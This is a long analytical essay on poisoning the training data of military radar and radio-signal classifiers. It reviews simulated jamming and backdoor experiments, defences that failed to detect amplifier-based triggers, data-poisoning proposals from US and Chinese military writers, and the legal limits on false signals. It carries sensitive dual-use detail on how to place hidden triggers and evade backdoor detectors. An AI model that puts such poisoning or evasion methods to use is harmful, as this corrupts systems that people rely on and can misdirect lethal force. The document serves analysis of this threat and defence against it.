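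Suppose analysts need four days to expose a false signal. If updates take seven months, analysts catch the signal long before it reaches an aircraft, but a withheld mode stays useful for seven months. If updates take three hours, the withheld mode stays useful for only three hours, but the false signal has three days and 21 hours to mislead crews. Faster updates therefore make a withheld mode useful for less time but give a false signal longer to mislead crews, unless checking also becomes faster.

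Analysts would probably need more than four days to detect a false signal. A good deception might last for years, in which case faster updating would only make the harm start sooner. But a delay helps catch false signals only if people use the time to check them, and Vedula and colleagues found that much of the delay was queueing.

An owner of reserve modes can respond to faster updates by holding more of them. Ten modes, used one after another, would give almost six years of surprise if each lasted seven months, but only 30 hours if each lasted three hours. In the second case, the owner would have good reason to save them for a single decisive attack. Vedula and colleagues warn that a software-defined radar can also generate new waveforms while it is operating. Such a radar depends less on secrets kept in peacetime, and the two sides compete over who can adapt faster.

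A fast cycle is most vulnerable to false signals at the labelling step. Andrle's wing identified the unfamiliar signal from what it knew stood at that location. An opponent could exploit the same reasoning by parking a real SA-20 in view of satellites and placing beside it a transmitter that imitates a common civil radar. If an automated tool labelled signals by location, the classifier would learn to identify the civil radar's signal as an SA-20, and aircraft would then report missile batteries all along the coast. Nobody has reported Russia doing this. It would be the reverse of the imaginary patrol boats, which made a missile radar look harmless.

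Open-set recognition gives little protection once the false examples are in the training data. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) describes detectors that should isolate both spoofed and new sources, but only when their signals differ from those the system has already learned. An opponent could also shift the classifier gradually, as in the slow poisoning of anomaly detectors, using each quick update to shift it further.

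The learning method used by Rabie and colleagues happens to block part of this. Their network reserves some of its parameters for each batch of training and freezes them, so that learning new types cannot damage its knowledge of old ones. A false example in a later batch could not change what the network had already learned about the SA-20. But the network would also freeze what it learned from the false example, and engineers would have to find that batch and remove it.

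Haigh accepts that no system is foolproof against manipulated data and considers varied data the best defence. Variety helps most when it comes from independent sources, such as photographs or a receiver on the other side of the radar, because an opponent would have to deceive all of them. More recordings of the same transmitter would only repeat the false signal. She also suggests encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. This would make the data unreadable without the key, but it would not keep out a false radar signal, which would arrive through the antenna and be encrypted with the rest.

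Some checks are possible even when updates are fast. During Project Overwatch, the pilot saw the old system's identification as well as the learned one, so any disagreement would have been visible. An air force could also let quick updates add threat warnings but require an analyst to check any update that would remove one. The analyst would then have a chance to catch the patrol-boat trick, though an opponent could still fill the display with imaginary SA-20s, which might keep aircraft away from places they needed to reach.

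## Radio experiments in which a transmitter corrupts a listener's training data

Nobody has publicly reported a state corrupting an opponent's radar classifier with false signals, but radio engineers have simulated similar attacks. In the closest experiment, a jammer learns to predict a transmitter by listening to it, and the transmitter deliberately departs from its normal behavior so that the jammer learns to predict it incorrectly. Other researchers have planted backdoors, which make a classifier err only when a chosen trigger is present. These attacks have higher success rates, but most of the experiments let the attacker label the training data, which a radar's owner cannot do.

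### A transmitter that makes mistakes on purpose

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) simulates a radio channel divided into short time slots. A background user transmits whenever it has data waiting, and a second transmitter tries to use the idle slots. At the start of each slot, the second transmitter measures the power on the channel, and a neural network uses the ten latest measurements to classify the slot as idle or busy. If the slot is classified as idle, the transmitter sends a data packet. The receiver replies with a brief acknowledgement if the packet arrives intact.

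A jammer listens from another position. It has no access to the transmitter's network or measurements, so it takes its own power readings and notes whether an acknowledgement follows. It can recognise an acknowledgement without decoding it, because it is a short burst after a longer transmission. The jammer trains on these readings, each labelled "acknowledgement" or "no acknowledgement". After training on 500 examples, it missed 4 of the transmitter's 95 successes in 500 further slots and raised 8 false alarms.

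The jammer then transmits briefly at the start of every slot in which it expects a success, so the transmitter measures the channel as busy and stays silent. Before the attack, the transmitter sent packets successfully in 95 of 96 idle slots. Under attack, it succeeded in only 3. Jamming the packets themselves with the same energy would have left it with 40 successes.

To defend itself, the transmitter sometimes acts against its own network's prediction, staying silent in a slot that looks idle or transmitting in one that looks busy. It makes these errors in the slots where the network is most confident, choosing among them at random so that the jammer has no pattern to learn. The network gives each slot a score between 0 and 1, and scores below a threshold count as idle. If the threshold is 0.25, a slot that scores 0.24 is close to a toss-up, so an error there would look to the jammer like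 ordinary noise. A slot that scores 0.01 is almost certainly idle, and the jammer has learned to expect a successful transmission in it, so silence there contradicts one of the most reliable patterns the jammer has learned.

The table gives the results. Throughput is the number of successful packets as a percentage of idle slots. (Sagduyu and colleagues' own table appears to have the headings of the jammer's two error rates the wrong way round, so the columns here follow their text.)

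| Share of slots with a deliberate error | Successes the jammer missed | Jammer's false alarms | Throughput under attack | Share of packets that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 7.0% | 15.6% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 35.3% | 8.9% | 41.7% | 28.8% |
| 40% | 42.7% | 10.1% | 51.0% | 18.2% |
| 60% | 69.4% | 17.1% | 76.0% | 18.1% |
| 80% | 93.2% | 10.9% | 56.3% | 13.3% |

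The defence worked best when the transmitter made errors in 60 per cent of slots, although the paper's summary refers to "a small number of incorrect transmissions". With errors in 10 per cent of slots, the transmitter recovered only a small part of what it had lost.

#### What the defence cost

At the 60 per cent level, the transmitter got 73 packets through, but the published ratios imply that it sent about 404. Before the attack, 95 of its 98 packets had got through. Most of the failed packets must have gone into slots that the background user was already occupying, so the background user's transmissions would have suffered as well.

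The error rates, which correspond to whole numbers of slots out of 500, can also be used to estimate how many successes the defence would lose without jamming. With no jammer, the transmitter would have had about 72 successes at the 60 per cent level, compared with 95 if it had behaved normally. It had 73 under attack, so the jammer was by then doing almost no net harm, and the defence itself caused nearly all the remaining loss.

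The loss of throughput need not be permanent, because the transmitter can adjust its share of deliberate errors while measuring the effect on its own throughput. If there is no jammer, every deliberate error lowers throughput, so the transmitter eventually stops making them. A radar's owner has no comparable measurement, because they can't see whether their false signals have entered an opponent's library, and may find out only in war.

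#### How much of the gain came from bad training data

The experiment does not isolate the effect of corrupted training data. The transmitter can't detect whether the jammer is learning or attacking, so it makes errors at the same rate throughout. Some of the jammer's mistakes therefore come from having learned a false pattern, and others from the transmitter's random choices during the attack, which even a perfect model of the transmitter could not predict.

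At the 60 per cent level the jammer failed to predict about 50 successes, yet 73 packets got through. The extra ones probably came from a side effect of the defence that is unrelated to the jammer's training. A transmitter that sometimes ignores busy readings will also ignore some of the false ones that the jammer creates.

Sagduyu and colleagues report a cleaner measurement of poisoning, but with the roles reversed. The transmitter periodically retrains its network on new measurements, and the jammer interferes only while the transmitter is collecting them. The jamming corrupts the power readings but not the labels, which record whether the background user was really transmitting. After the jammer stops, the transmitter sends 158 packets in 500 slots, of which 62 fail, whereas before the poisoning it sent 98 and 3 failed. Throughput falls from 99 to 87 per cent. This is a much smaller drop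 than the fall to 3 per cent under direct attack, but it comes entirely from the training data. The order of events is also closer to that of peacetime deception, where the false signals stop before the fighting starts.

#### Silence and false signals

The transmitter's deliberate errors combine two practices that must be distinguished in radar. Staying silent in an idle slot withholds behaviour that the jammer would otherwise have recorded, while transmitting in a busy slot is a misleading emission. The background user occupied about four-fifths of the slots, so most of the errors must have been transmissions.

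However, the silences probably did more to corrupt the labels. Each silence in an idle slot removes an expected acknowledgement. A packet sent in a busy slot usually fails, so the jammer records "no acknowledgement", as it would have if the transmitter had stayed silent. The label is false only when the packet succeeds. In the retraining test, 8 of 69 packets sent in busy slots succeeded. If the same rate applies here, errors in 60 per cent of slots would remove about 58 acknowledgements and add about 28. This is a rough estimate, and Sagduyu and colleagues did not test the two kinds of error separately, but it suggests that withholding transmissions, rather than sending misleading ones, accounts for about two-thirds of the false labels.

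Sagduyu and colleagues also describe a variant that relies more on false signals. The receiver, instead of the transmitter, misleads the jammer by acknowledging packets that never came and ignoring some that did. The false acknowledgements are sent only to be overheard, like a signal that a patrol boat sends for a foreign listening post to intercept. This variant would also spare the background user most of the interference. They expect the jammer to end up with the same classifier, but they give no separate results.

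#### A listener that does not learn

Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi (2018), in *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks*, tested the defence against a jammer that attacks the packets themselves. The channel was usually idle, and the transmitter averaged 0.766 successful packets per slot without jamming and 0.050 with it. Making deliberate errors in 20 per cent of slots raised the average under jamming to 0.216, the best result, and higher error rates lowered it. The defence recovered much less than in the 2019 study and worked best at a third of the error rate, so neither study's best rate is a general rule.

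Erpek and colleagues also tried the defence on jammers that do not learn. Against a jammer that transmits whenever it measures enough power on the channel, deliberate errors in 20 per cent of slots lowered the transmitter's throughput from 0.140 to 0.120. Against a jammer that transmits at random, throughput fell from 0.383 to 0.306. False behaviour helps only against an opponent that is learning from it, and otherwise the transmitter loses throughput for no benefit. A state that sends misleading radar signals in peacetime takes the same risk if the opponent discards the recordings or relies on other sources.

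One technique in the 2018 study could make a listener more vulnerable to false data. To save time, the jammer collects only ten real examples and uses a second neural network to generate 500 artificial ones that resemble them. This cut the share of successful transmissions it missed from 21 to 11 per cent, about as good as using 500 real examples. Listeners with only a few recordings of a rare radar might do the same. But if two of the ten recordings were false, the artificial examples would presumably reproduce the error many times over. Erpek and colleagues did not test whether this happens, because they did not combine the technique with the defence.

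Later work has not settled how well the defence would work in other settings. *Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (2020) describes it again without a new test, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks*, Pourranjbar, Kaddoum and colleagues (2021) also deceive a jammer in simulation, but they lure it onto a sacrificial channel while the real users communicate on others. This decoy is meant to work immediately and does not depend on corrupting a training set.

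### How close the jammer is to a radar listener

The 2019 experiment is the best laboratory parallel to misleading peacetime emission because the transmitter has no access to the jammer's computer, recordings or labels. The jammer collects the data, labels it and trains the classifier itself, as the listeners do in the patrol-boat example. The transmitter can influence the classifier only through behavior that the jammer can observe.

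The jammer, however, labels its data with one mechanical rule that the transmitter knows, while analysts label a radar signal using its position, photographs and knowledge of the weapon nearby, and can leave out a doubtful recording. An error in the transmitter's most predictable slots does the most damage to a program, but a person would find the same error the most suspicious, and no person checks the jammer's data for tricks.

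The jammer also learns how one known transmitter behaves, while a radar library is used to identify which type of radar is transmitting. A radar that switches on at odd hours in peacetime might mislead an opponent about when it will transmit, but the opponent would still recognise its pulses. To make a classifier misidentify the radar, the owner would have to alter the signal itself or transmit a copy of it from a misleading location.

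The experiment is a computer simulation with one channel, fixed positions and a few hundred time slots. The simulated jammer does not check for deception and never changes its method. Real listeners have years to compare recordings and can move to another position to check them.

### Backdoors in modulation classifiers

A larger group of experiments concerns classifiers that recognise modulation, the way a transmitter varies a radio wave to carry data. These are closely related to radar classifiers, since armed forces use them on intercepted communications.

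Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, introduced backdoors to this field. Their trigger was a small shift in a signal's phase, its position in the wave's cycle. After the attacker altered and relabelled 10 per cent of the training examples, the classifier put more than 90 per cent of triggered signals into the attacker's chosen category but remained almost as accurate as before on ordinary signals. The victim trained the classifier, but the attacker needed access to the training data to change the labels.

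#### The hidden backdoor of 2023

Huang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, avoided using wrong labels, the most obvious clue that training data has been poisoned. Each altered example in their attack belongs to the category on its label, and standard statistical tests confirm this. But small changes make the neural network process the example as if it were a signal from another category with the trigger added. The network thus learns to associate the trigger with the wrong category.

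The attacker places poisoned examples in an open dataset and waits for the victim to train on it. These examples made up 40 per cent of the target category, and the attack succeeded almost every time. The classifier still made few errors on clean signals as long as noise was not too strong.

This removes one obstacle to deceiving a radar listener, since an analyst who checked the labels would find nothing to correct. The F-35's reflectors raise a similar problem, because the label is right but the signature is unrepresentative. But Huang and colleagues computed their changes using a copy of the network the victim would use, and added the finished examples to the dataset as files. Noise and distortion could erase such fine changes from a signal sent over the air. A radar's owner would not normally know the listener's network either.

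#### The amplifier as a trigger

Salmi and Bogucka (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, moved the alteration to the transmitter. An amplifier has a maximum output, so it flattens the peaks of a signal that is too strong, which distorts the signal. Every real amplifier does this to some extent. In the simulated attack, the adversary makes the amplifier distort some signals slightly more than usual, and this extra distortion is the trigger.

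With 5 per cent of the signals altered, the attack succeeded about 95 per cent of the time when the signal was roughly six times as strong as the noise, and more than 92 per cent of the time even when the noise was about six times as strong as the signal. Two earlier attacks, which altered the data after reception, had to alter 12 and 15 per cent of it to achieve the same result. The backdoored classifier's accuracy on clean signals was within about 2 percentage points of a clean classifier's, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the backdoor.

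Salmi and Bogucka tried three defences, and none of them worked:

- Neural Cleanse looks for a category into which an unusually small change will push any signal. It treats a score above 2 as suspicious, and every category scored between 0.92 and 1.13.
- STRIP disturbs an incoming signal in various ways and checks whether the classifier's answer stays suspiciously constant. The answers for triggered signals varied almost exactly as much as those for clean ones.
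- Activation clustering examines how the network responds internally to the signals in a category, and checks whether they fall into two distinct groups. A clear split would have scored above 0.4, and the result was about 0.07.

The failure of activation clustering is the most worrying of the three because the method had caught both the 2019 and the 2023 backdoors. Salmi and Bogucka say it failed because amplifier distortion spreads through the whole signal and resembles natural wear. If they are right, listeners can't simply discard recordings with odd distortion, because many legitimate transmitters have worn or badly adjusted amplifiers.

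Their companion paper, *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026), suggests that the success rate depends a good deal on the method. They placed a trigger in the part of the signal to which the classifier was most sensitive. The attack succeeded 69 to 80 per cent of the time against one type of network and about as well against two others, without any knowledge of their internal workings. Activation clustering detected only 8 per cent of the cases.

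The amplifier study uses a physical trigger on the grounds that a well-guarded dataset is hard to break into. But the adversary in the study also changes the labels of the altered signals and trains the classifier. Someone with that much access would have little need to tamper with an amplifier. On a more charitable reading, the transmitter supplies its own labels, for example by announcing its modulation while helping engineers collect training data. That could happen in a civilian network, but a hostile radar does not announce its type to the people intercepting it.

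The trigger would also need changes to work on radar. The simulated signals vary constantly in strength, so they always have peaks near the amplifier's limit. But many pulsed radars run their amplifiers at the limit throughout each pulse, which leaves little room for a trigger of this kind.

### Who writes the labels

All five experiments used simulated signals. They differ mainly in how much they let the attacker control.

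| Study | Who attaches the labels | Who trains the classifier | Share of data altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagduyu and colleagues, deliberate errors | Listener | Listener | 60% of slots at best |
| Davaslioglu and Sagduyu | Attacker, for altered examples | Listener | 10% |
| Huang and colleagues | Attacker, but the labels look correct | Listener | 40% of one category |
| Salmi and Bogucka, amplifier | Attacker, for altered examples | Attacker | 5% |
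| Salmi and Bogucka, sensitive part of the signal | Attacker, for altered examples | Listener | About 4% |

The attacks that need to alter the least data are those in which the attacker rewrites the labels. The experiments differ in too many ways to prove that label control is the cause, but it would not be surprising, because every altered example trains the model incorrectly when the attacker writes the labels, while some still train it correctly when the listener does.

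A navy might send 1,000 guidance-radar signals with every sixteenth pulse missing, hoping that listeners will label them all as navigation radar. If analysts recognise 400 of them as guidance radar, the classifier trains on signals with the same gap but different labels, 600 navigation and 400 guidance, which weakens the backdoor. The analysts also get 400 chances to notice the missing pulses and look for them in the other 600 signals. None of the backdoor studies includes failed deceptions of this kind.

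*Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, notes that an adversary in a real wireless system can influence a classifier's input data only through the channel, which weakens and changes the adversary's signal. *Replicating the Signature* (2026), a study of how one radio can impersonate another, notes that most earlier work nevertheless fed the attacker's signal straight into the classifier. Over the air, the attacker's transmitter, the victim's receiver and the path between them each add distortion.

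A trigger made of missing pulses should survive those distortions fairly well over a long path, although a receiver that loses pulses at random would sometimes produce the trigger by accident. A trigger made of slight amplifier distortion would be harder to preserve, and the listener's own receiver could add something similar to every recording.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without transmitting anything. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) puts the backdoor into a pre-trained model that other engineers then adapt to their own signals. The attacker must get the compromised model into the victim's software supply, so this attack is closer to sabotage than to radar deception.

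#### What 5 per cent means in practice

A share such as 5 per cent is hard to convert into ships and flying hours because the conversion depends on what the listener counts as one example. In the modulation studies, an example is a brief snippet of signal. If listeners treat each radar pulse as an example, false data takes very little time to transmit. White and colleagues obtained roughly 4,000 pulses from each four-second recording of a radar-like transmitter. At that rate, a navy could supply 5 per cent of a 100,000-pulse dataset in five seconds.

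A careful listener would count encounters rather than pulses. If the dataset contained 2,000 encounters, the navy would need about 100 false ones to reach 5 per cent, probably on different days and in different places. Counting encounters, or limiting how many pulses each one can contribute, seems a simple and useful defence. It would not help much with a rare radar, for which the listener may have only ten encounters.

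Rare radars also make poisoning harder to notice. If one type makes up a fraction β of the test recordings, then even a classifier that gets every one of them wrong loses at most β in overall accuracy:

accuracy before − accuracy after ≤ β

With β at 0.5 per cent, accuracy might fall from 98 to 97.5 per cent while the classifier stops recognising the one missile radar that matters most. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) makes this argument for electronic warfare, though its experiments used sound recordings. Listeners can guard against this by checking accuracy separately for each type of radar, but the check requires recordings of the rare type that they know to be genuine, and those are the recordings an opponent can most easily withhold.

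### The missing test on radar

No published experiment appears to have trained a radar classifier on signals that an opponent falsified over the air. One reason is that real recordings are secret. *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023) uses artificial sequences of pulse intervals, and three years later White and colleagues recorded their own dataset because they still considered public data too scarce.

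Their recordings would be a reasonable place to start. Four receiver channels with different combinations of antennas and amplifiers simultaneously recorded pulses from real transmitters in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs reflections. Researchers could add a trigger to some of the transmissions, train the classifier on one channel's data, and see whether the backdoor still works on another channel or the next day. That would test the physical part of the problem, but to test the labelling they would also need people or software to work out what each transmitter was.

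White and colleagues also point out that a transmitter's hardware fingerprint may be hard to fake, so it could help expose signals that imitate another radar. This would work against an imitation of a radar whose fingerprint the listener already has, but not against an owner who transmits misleading signals from the genuine radar.

Researchers have come closer to real conditions when deceiving trained classifiers than when corrupting training data. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) considers a transmitter that adds small disturbances to its signal to fool an eavesdropper trying to identify it. The study uses real Wi-Fi signals recorded on five days, with four for training and the fifth for testing, but the transmitter does not alter the training data.

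The nearest work on radar itself is theoretical. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, imagine a "cognitive" radar, which adapts its behaviour to each target, and an opponent who tries to work out what the radar is aiming for. The opponent manoeuvres in different ways and records the radar's responses. If α describes a manoeuvre and β the radar's response to it, the radar solves

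choose β to maximise u(β), subject to α · β ≤ 1

where u is the radar's private measure of success and the constraint limits its resources. Economists use the same mathematics to infer a shopper's tastes from what the shopper buys at different prices. With enough pairs of α and β, the opponent can find all the versions of u that would explain the radar's choices.

The radar protects itself by choosing responses slightly worse than the best available, so that its true aims barely fit the opponent's record but its loss of performance stays below a set limit. In Pattanayak and colleagues' numerical examples, a small loss was enough to hide the radar's strategy to a large extent. This is a much smaller sacrifice than errors in 60 per cent of slots, probably because the opponent's method depends on the radar's choices being nearly perfect, so small imperfections are enough to disrupt it.

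Like the jammer in the 2019 study, this opponent records genuine behaviour and draws a false conclusion from it. Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the opponent does not suspect the radar of masking its strategy, and their basic scheme requires the radar to know the opponent's inference method. Their opponent already knows which radar it is observing and is trying to learn how that radar makes decisions. As radars become more adaptive, listeners will also need to learn how they make decisions, which they cannot get from a table of pulse widths and intervals.

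## Current proposals to poison military data and the law on false signals

Since 2025 a US Army lawyer has urged the United States to poison the data behind its opponents' military AI, Chinese military writers have described ways of doing the same, and an Israeli analyst has warned governments to expect it. None of them cites a case of a state doing this to a military system. They write mostly about altering stored data or fooling sensors in battle, and much less about sending false signals in peacetime for an opponent to record.

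### Who proposes or expects poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, the US Army lawyer, made the most direct proposal in June 2025. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian systems in peacetime, so that in war they misidentify American equipment or misread the battlefield. (The institute, which is part of the US Military Academy at West Point, publishes such articles without endorsing them.)

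Conti would rely heavily on spies. He thinks using a compromised engineer inside the opponent's programme would be the option most likely to succeed, but also the riskiest. Alternatives include backdoors and small distortions that build up over time. He sees an opening in the international market for AI talent, and cites a figure that over 90 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay there after graduating. But those who stay would find it hard to alter files in a Chinese military laboratory.

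This plan is much closer to the backdoor experiments than to past radar deception, because Conti's agent would write the false labels directly. Conti compares it to the sabotage of ciphers in the Second World War.

The Chinese ideas include more physical deception. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, published in November 2025, reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) newspaper divided "counter-AI warfare" into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. Data attacks include feeding an opponent junk, slipping corrupted examples into its data, and fitting vehicles with coatings and emitters that imitate another platform. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists backdoors.

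The imaginary patrol boats would carry emitters that imitate other platforms, and Chinese companies already sell simulators that replay hostile radar signals to confuse receivers. But the PLA writers want such equipment to mislead reconnaissance as it happens, and Defense One does not report anyone using it to fill a foreign library with false recordings.

The actions Defense One does report are decoy drills. In an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, the Red force set out dummy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected the dummies as targets, and Blue revealed its firing positions by shooting at them. The umpires ruled that Blue had lost more than half its firing units. In August 2023 a drone regiment also added false targets to its training. These drills tested whether decoys could fool sensors and crews during an exercise,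 without altering anyone's training data. A foreign satellite might have recorded the dummy guns, and analysts might have labelled them as real, but nothing suggests that the PLA planned this.

Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (April 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats poisoning mainly as a danger to defend against. Hershkovitz warns that poisoned data could make a military classifier miss enemy forces or mistake friendly ones for the enemy. A satellite system might keep making such errors for months, because nobody can easily check its results on the spot.

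Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", which is fair for public data, but none of the primer's four main cases is military. They concern a Microsoft chatbot; Wikipedia and a public image collection; a Russian-linked propaganda network; and a study of doses of the drug warfarin. The primer also includes a sticker that made a vision system misread a stop sign, but nobody had corrupted that model's training data. For several of the military risks, Hershkovitz cites Conti's article, so the primer and the article are not independent evidence that the threat is real.

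### RAND's comparison with the Second World War

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues were more sceptical about attacks on military AI in a 2022 RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested the electronic warfare of the Second World War as a guide, in which each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radios and radars. They concluded that the most important thing is to notice quickly when the enemy has defeated a device, and to withdraw and replace it quickly. For AI, they expected engineers to need days or weeks to develop a fix and hours to install it. The time needed to notice an attack was much harder to predict and depended partly on luck.

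The comparison works well for the attacks studied, which try to hide an object from a trained classifier. One simulation added corner reflectors, which return a strong radar echo, to vehicles in radar images. The classifier's score for finding and naming the vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining it on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56. An enemy who used this trick would lose the advantage as soon as the other side noticed and retrained its classifier.

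Poisoning is harder to notice than the jamming of 1942, which put noise on a screen where a watch officer could see it. A poisoned classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and may first do so in war. Poisoning is also harder to repair. Retraining worked for Zhang and colleagues because they knew which vehicle was under each reflector. An air force with false labels in its data would retrain on them and get the same errors until someone found the false labels.

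Taking more measurements also helps less. Zhang and colleagues imagine a disguise that works in 99 per cent of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the classifier would still get

30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames right per second

or one about every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track a vehicle. However, this assumes that the errors in different frames are independent. A classifier that has learned to treat a missile radar as a navigation radar will probably make the same mistake on every pulse.

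Their findings on physical delivery are more relevant to false radar signals. Patterns added digitally to images cut detection almost to zero. When the researchers printed similar patterns and attached them to a Jeep, the effect disappeared once the camera drone climbed above about 100 feet. In a test on voice recordings, simply lowering the sampling rate did more damage than a sophisticated attack. The speaker-recognition system was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings, 70 per cent after the sophisticated attack and 32 per cent at the lower sampling rate. Conti calls poisoning cheap, but a government would need to compare it with the jammers and decoys the same money could buy.

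Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Their study left out ELINT, decoys and corrupted training data, so people who maintain radar libraries can take little reassurance from it.

### Ruses, perfidy and responsibility for an attack

The law of armed conflict allows a great deal of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means persuading the enemy that the law protects someone and then betraying that trust. Examples include pretending to surrender and pretending to be a civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts an older ban on treacherous killing.

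In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) regards most countermeasures against AI as lawful ruses, like smokescreens against laser-guided bombs. Withholding a radar mode is even less of a legal problem, since it is ordinary military secrecy. The legality of a false signal depends on what it imitates. A tank may imitate another tank. A missile ship may probably also use a guidance radar that resembles a navigation radar, because warships and merchant ships both carry navigation radars, so the signal does not identify the ship as civilian. But if the ship also sent a merchant vessel's identification code, then shot down an aircraft that came to inspect it, the navy would have great trouble defending that as a ruse. Article 38 separately forbids the misuse of protected signals, including those that identify medical aircraft.

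It is less clear whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine, since the rule concerns an adversary's trust. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (October 2024) notes that few people have examined how the rules on perfidy and on precautions to protect civilians apply to poisoning and similar attacks. Kwik belongs to a team drafting a manual on the law for AI in war, a 2025–2027 project, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*.

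It is also an open question who is responsible for the results. Someone who hacks into a weapon and steers it is clearly the attacker, but with a poisoned classifier, one side launches the weapon and the other has caused it to choose the wrong target, perhaps years before. Kwik argues that responsibility should depend on whether whoever created the countermeasure could foresee the harm. On this view, an army that makes an enemy's system classify handbags as rifles near a busy market should bear an attacker's duties towards the people there.

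The same problem arises without poisoning. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* gives the example of Ukraine, where electronic warfare makes incoming missiles miss their targets and land elsewhere.

The two radar tricks imagined earlier would fare very differently under Kwik's test. Patrol boats that make a missile radar look harmless mainly endanger enemy aircrew, but a transmitter that leads an enemy to mistake civil radars for missile batteries makes attacks on those radars more likely. Its owner could hardly claim not to have foreseen such attacks.

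The law of armed conflict does not govern a signal sent in peacetime. Conti accepts this but recommends following the law's principles. If the deception later causes casualties in war, lawyers will still have to decide who was responsible for them.

### American authority for covert action

Conti proposes carrying out the poisoning under Title 50 of the US Code, which governs covert action, meaning activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government acknowledging its role. The president must approve covert action in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress. Conti expects intelligence agencies to lead, with technical help from the Defense Department, and offers the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a model.

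However, section 3093 of Title 50 excludes traditional military activities from its definition of covert action, an exception that Conti does not discuss. An American warship that ran its own radar in a misleading way would probably fall within this exception, so the navy might not need a presidential finding. In 2018 Congress also classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, which could cover some tampering with stored data. Placing an agent in a foreign laboratory looks much more like covert action.

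Political controls may therefore be weaker for false radar signals, which reach everyone who is listening, than for an agent's tampering, which can be limited to a single dataset. In either case, a finding determines only who may authorise the operation under American law and does not change what international law permits.

### The ban on false radio signals

The rules of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio and telecommunications, seem to prohibit misleading emissions outright. Article 15 of its Radio Regulations, *Interferences*, forbids all stations to transmit "false or misleading signals", and Article 19, *Identification of stations*, prohibits transmissions with a false or misleading identification. In the ITU constitution, governments also agree to take steps against false distress, urgency, safety and identification signals.

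No such rule requires a radar's owner to show every mode. Article 15 forbids unnecessary transmissions and limits a station to the power it needs, so an owner can argue that keeping a mode off the air is consistent with the article. A reflector on a stealth aircraft transmits nothing of its own, so the ban on false signals does not seem to apply to it.

Article 48 of the constitution gives military stations a large exemption, under which states keep "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". Those installations must still, "so far as possible", follow the rules on helping in cases of distress, preventing harmful interference, and using the right frequencies and types of emission, but the article does not list the ban on false signals among these rules.

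A government that objected to the patrol boats could argue, though weakly, that military stations should follow the ban as a measure against interference because it belongs to an article about interference. The constitution defines harmful interference as something that endangers a safety service or seriously disrupts a legitimate radio service, and imitation radar pulses recorded at a foreign listening post would not normally do either. False distress calls and false aircraft transponder codes are much harder to defend, since they can endanger rescuers and airliners.

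Enforcement is also weak. A government that detects a serious breach complains to the government responsible for the station, which must then establish the facts and act. If the responsible government ordered the false signals, it would be investigating itself. By complaining, the other government would also reveal what it had intercepted and that it had not been fooled.

According to Kratos' *Article 48 of the ITU Constitution*, an article in a satellite company's magazine, governments have invoked the exemption to end ITU inquiries and to hide that a satellite network they claimed to operate did not exist. In 2022 the ITU board that oversees the Radio Regulations asked member states to confirm that the exemption covers frequencies used only by military installations, and not those shared with civilian ones. On that reading, a navy could invoke Article 48 if it sent misleading signals from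 its own patrol boats, but a government would have a much weaker case if it sent them from fishing boats or a civilian port radar.

### Treaties against hiding missile tests

States have also occasionally agreed to limit how much information they withhold. A missile on a test flight radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to the ground. This telemetry also helps foreign listeners estimate what the missile can do, so a country can withhold it by encrypting it.

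The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II arms-control treaty in 1979, but it never entered into force. Article XV prohibited deliberate concealment that impeded verification. An agreed understanding attached to the article let each side encrypt telemetry unless the encryption impeded verification. This limit was hard to enforce because, to show a violation, a country would have had to explain which measurements it needed, revealing something about its own intelligence methods.

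START I, signed in 1991, was stricter. Article X required each side to broadcast the telemetry from its flight tests of long-range ballistic missiles and to give the other side recordings. With limited exceptions, it banned encryption, jamming, narrow beams that listeners could not pick up, and capsules that stored the data for later recovery. But the testing country still chose what to measure, so it could keep something secret by not measuring it. The treaty expired in 2009, and its successor did not repeat the general ban on encryption.

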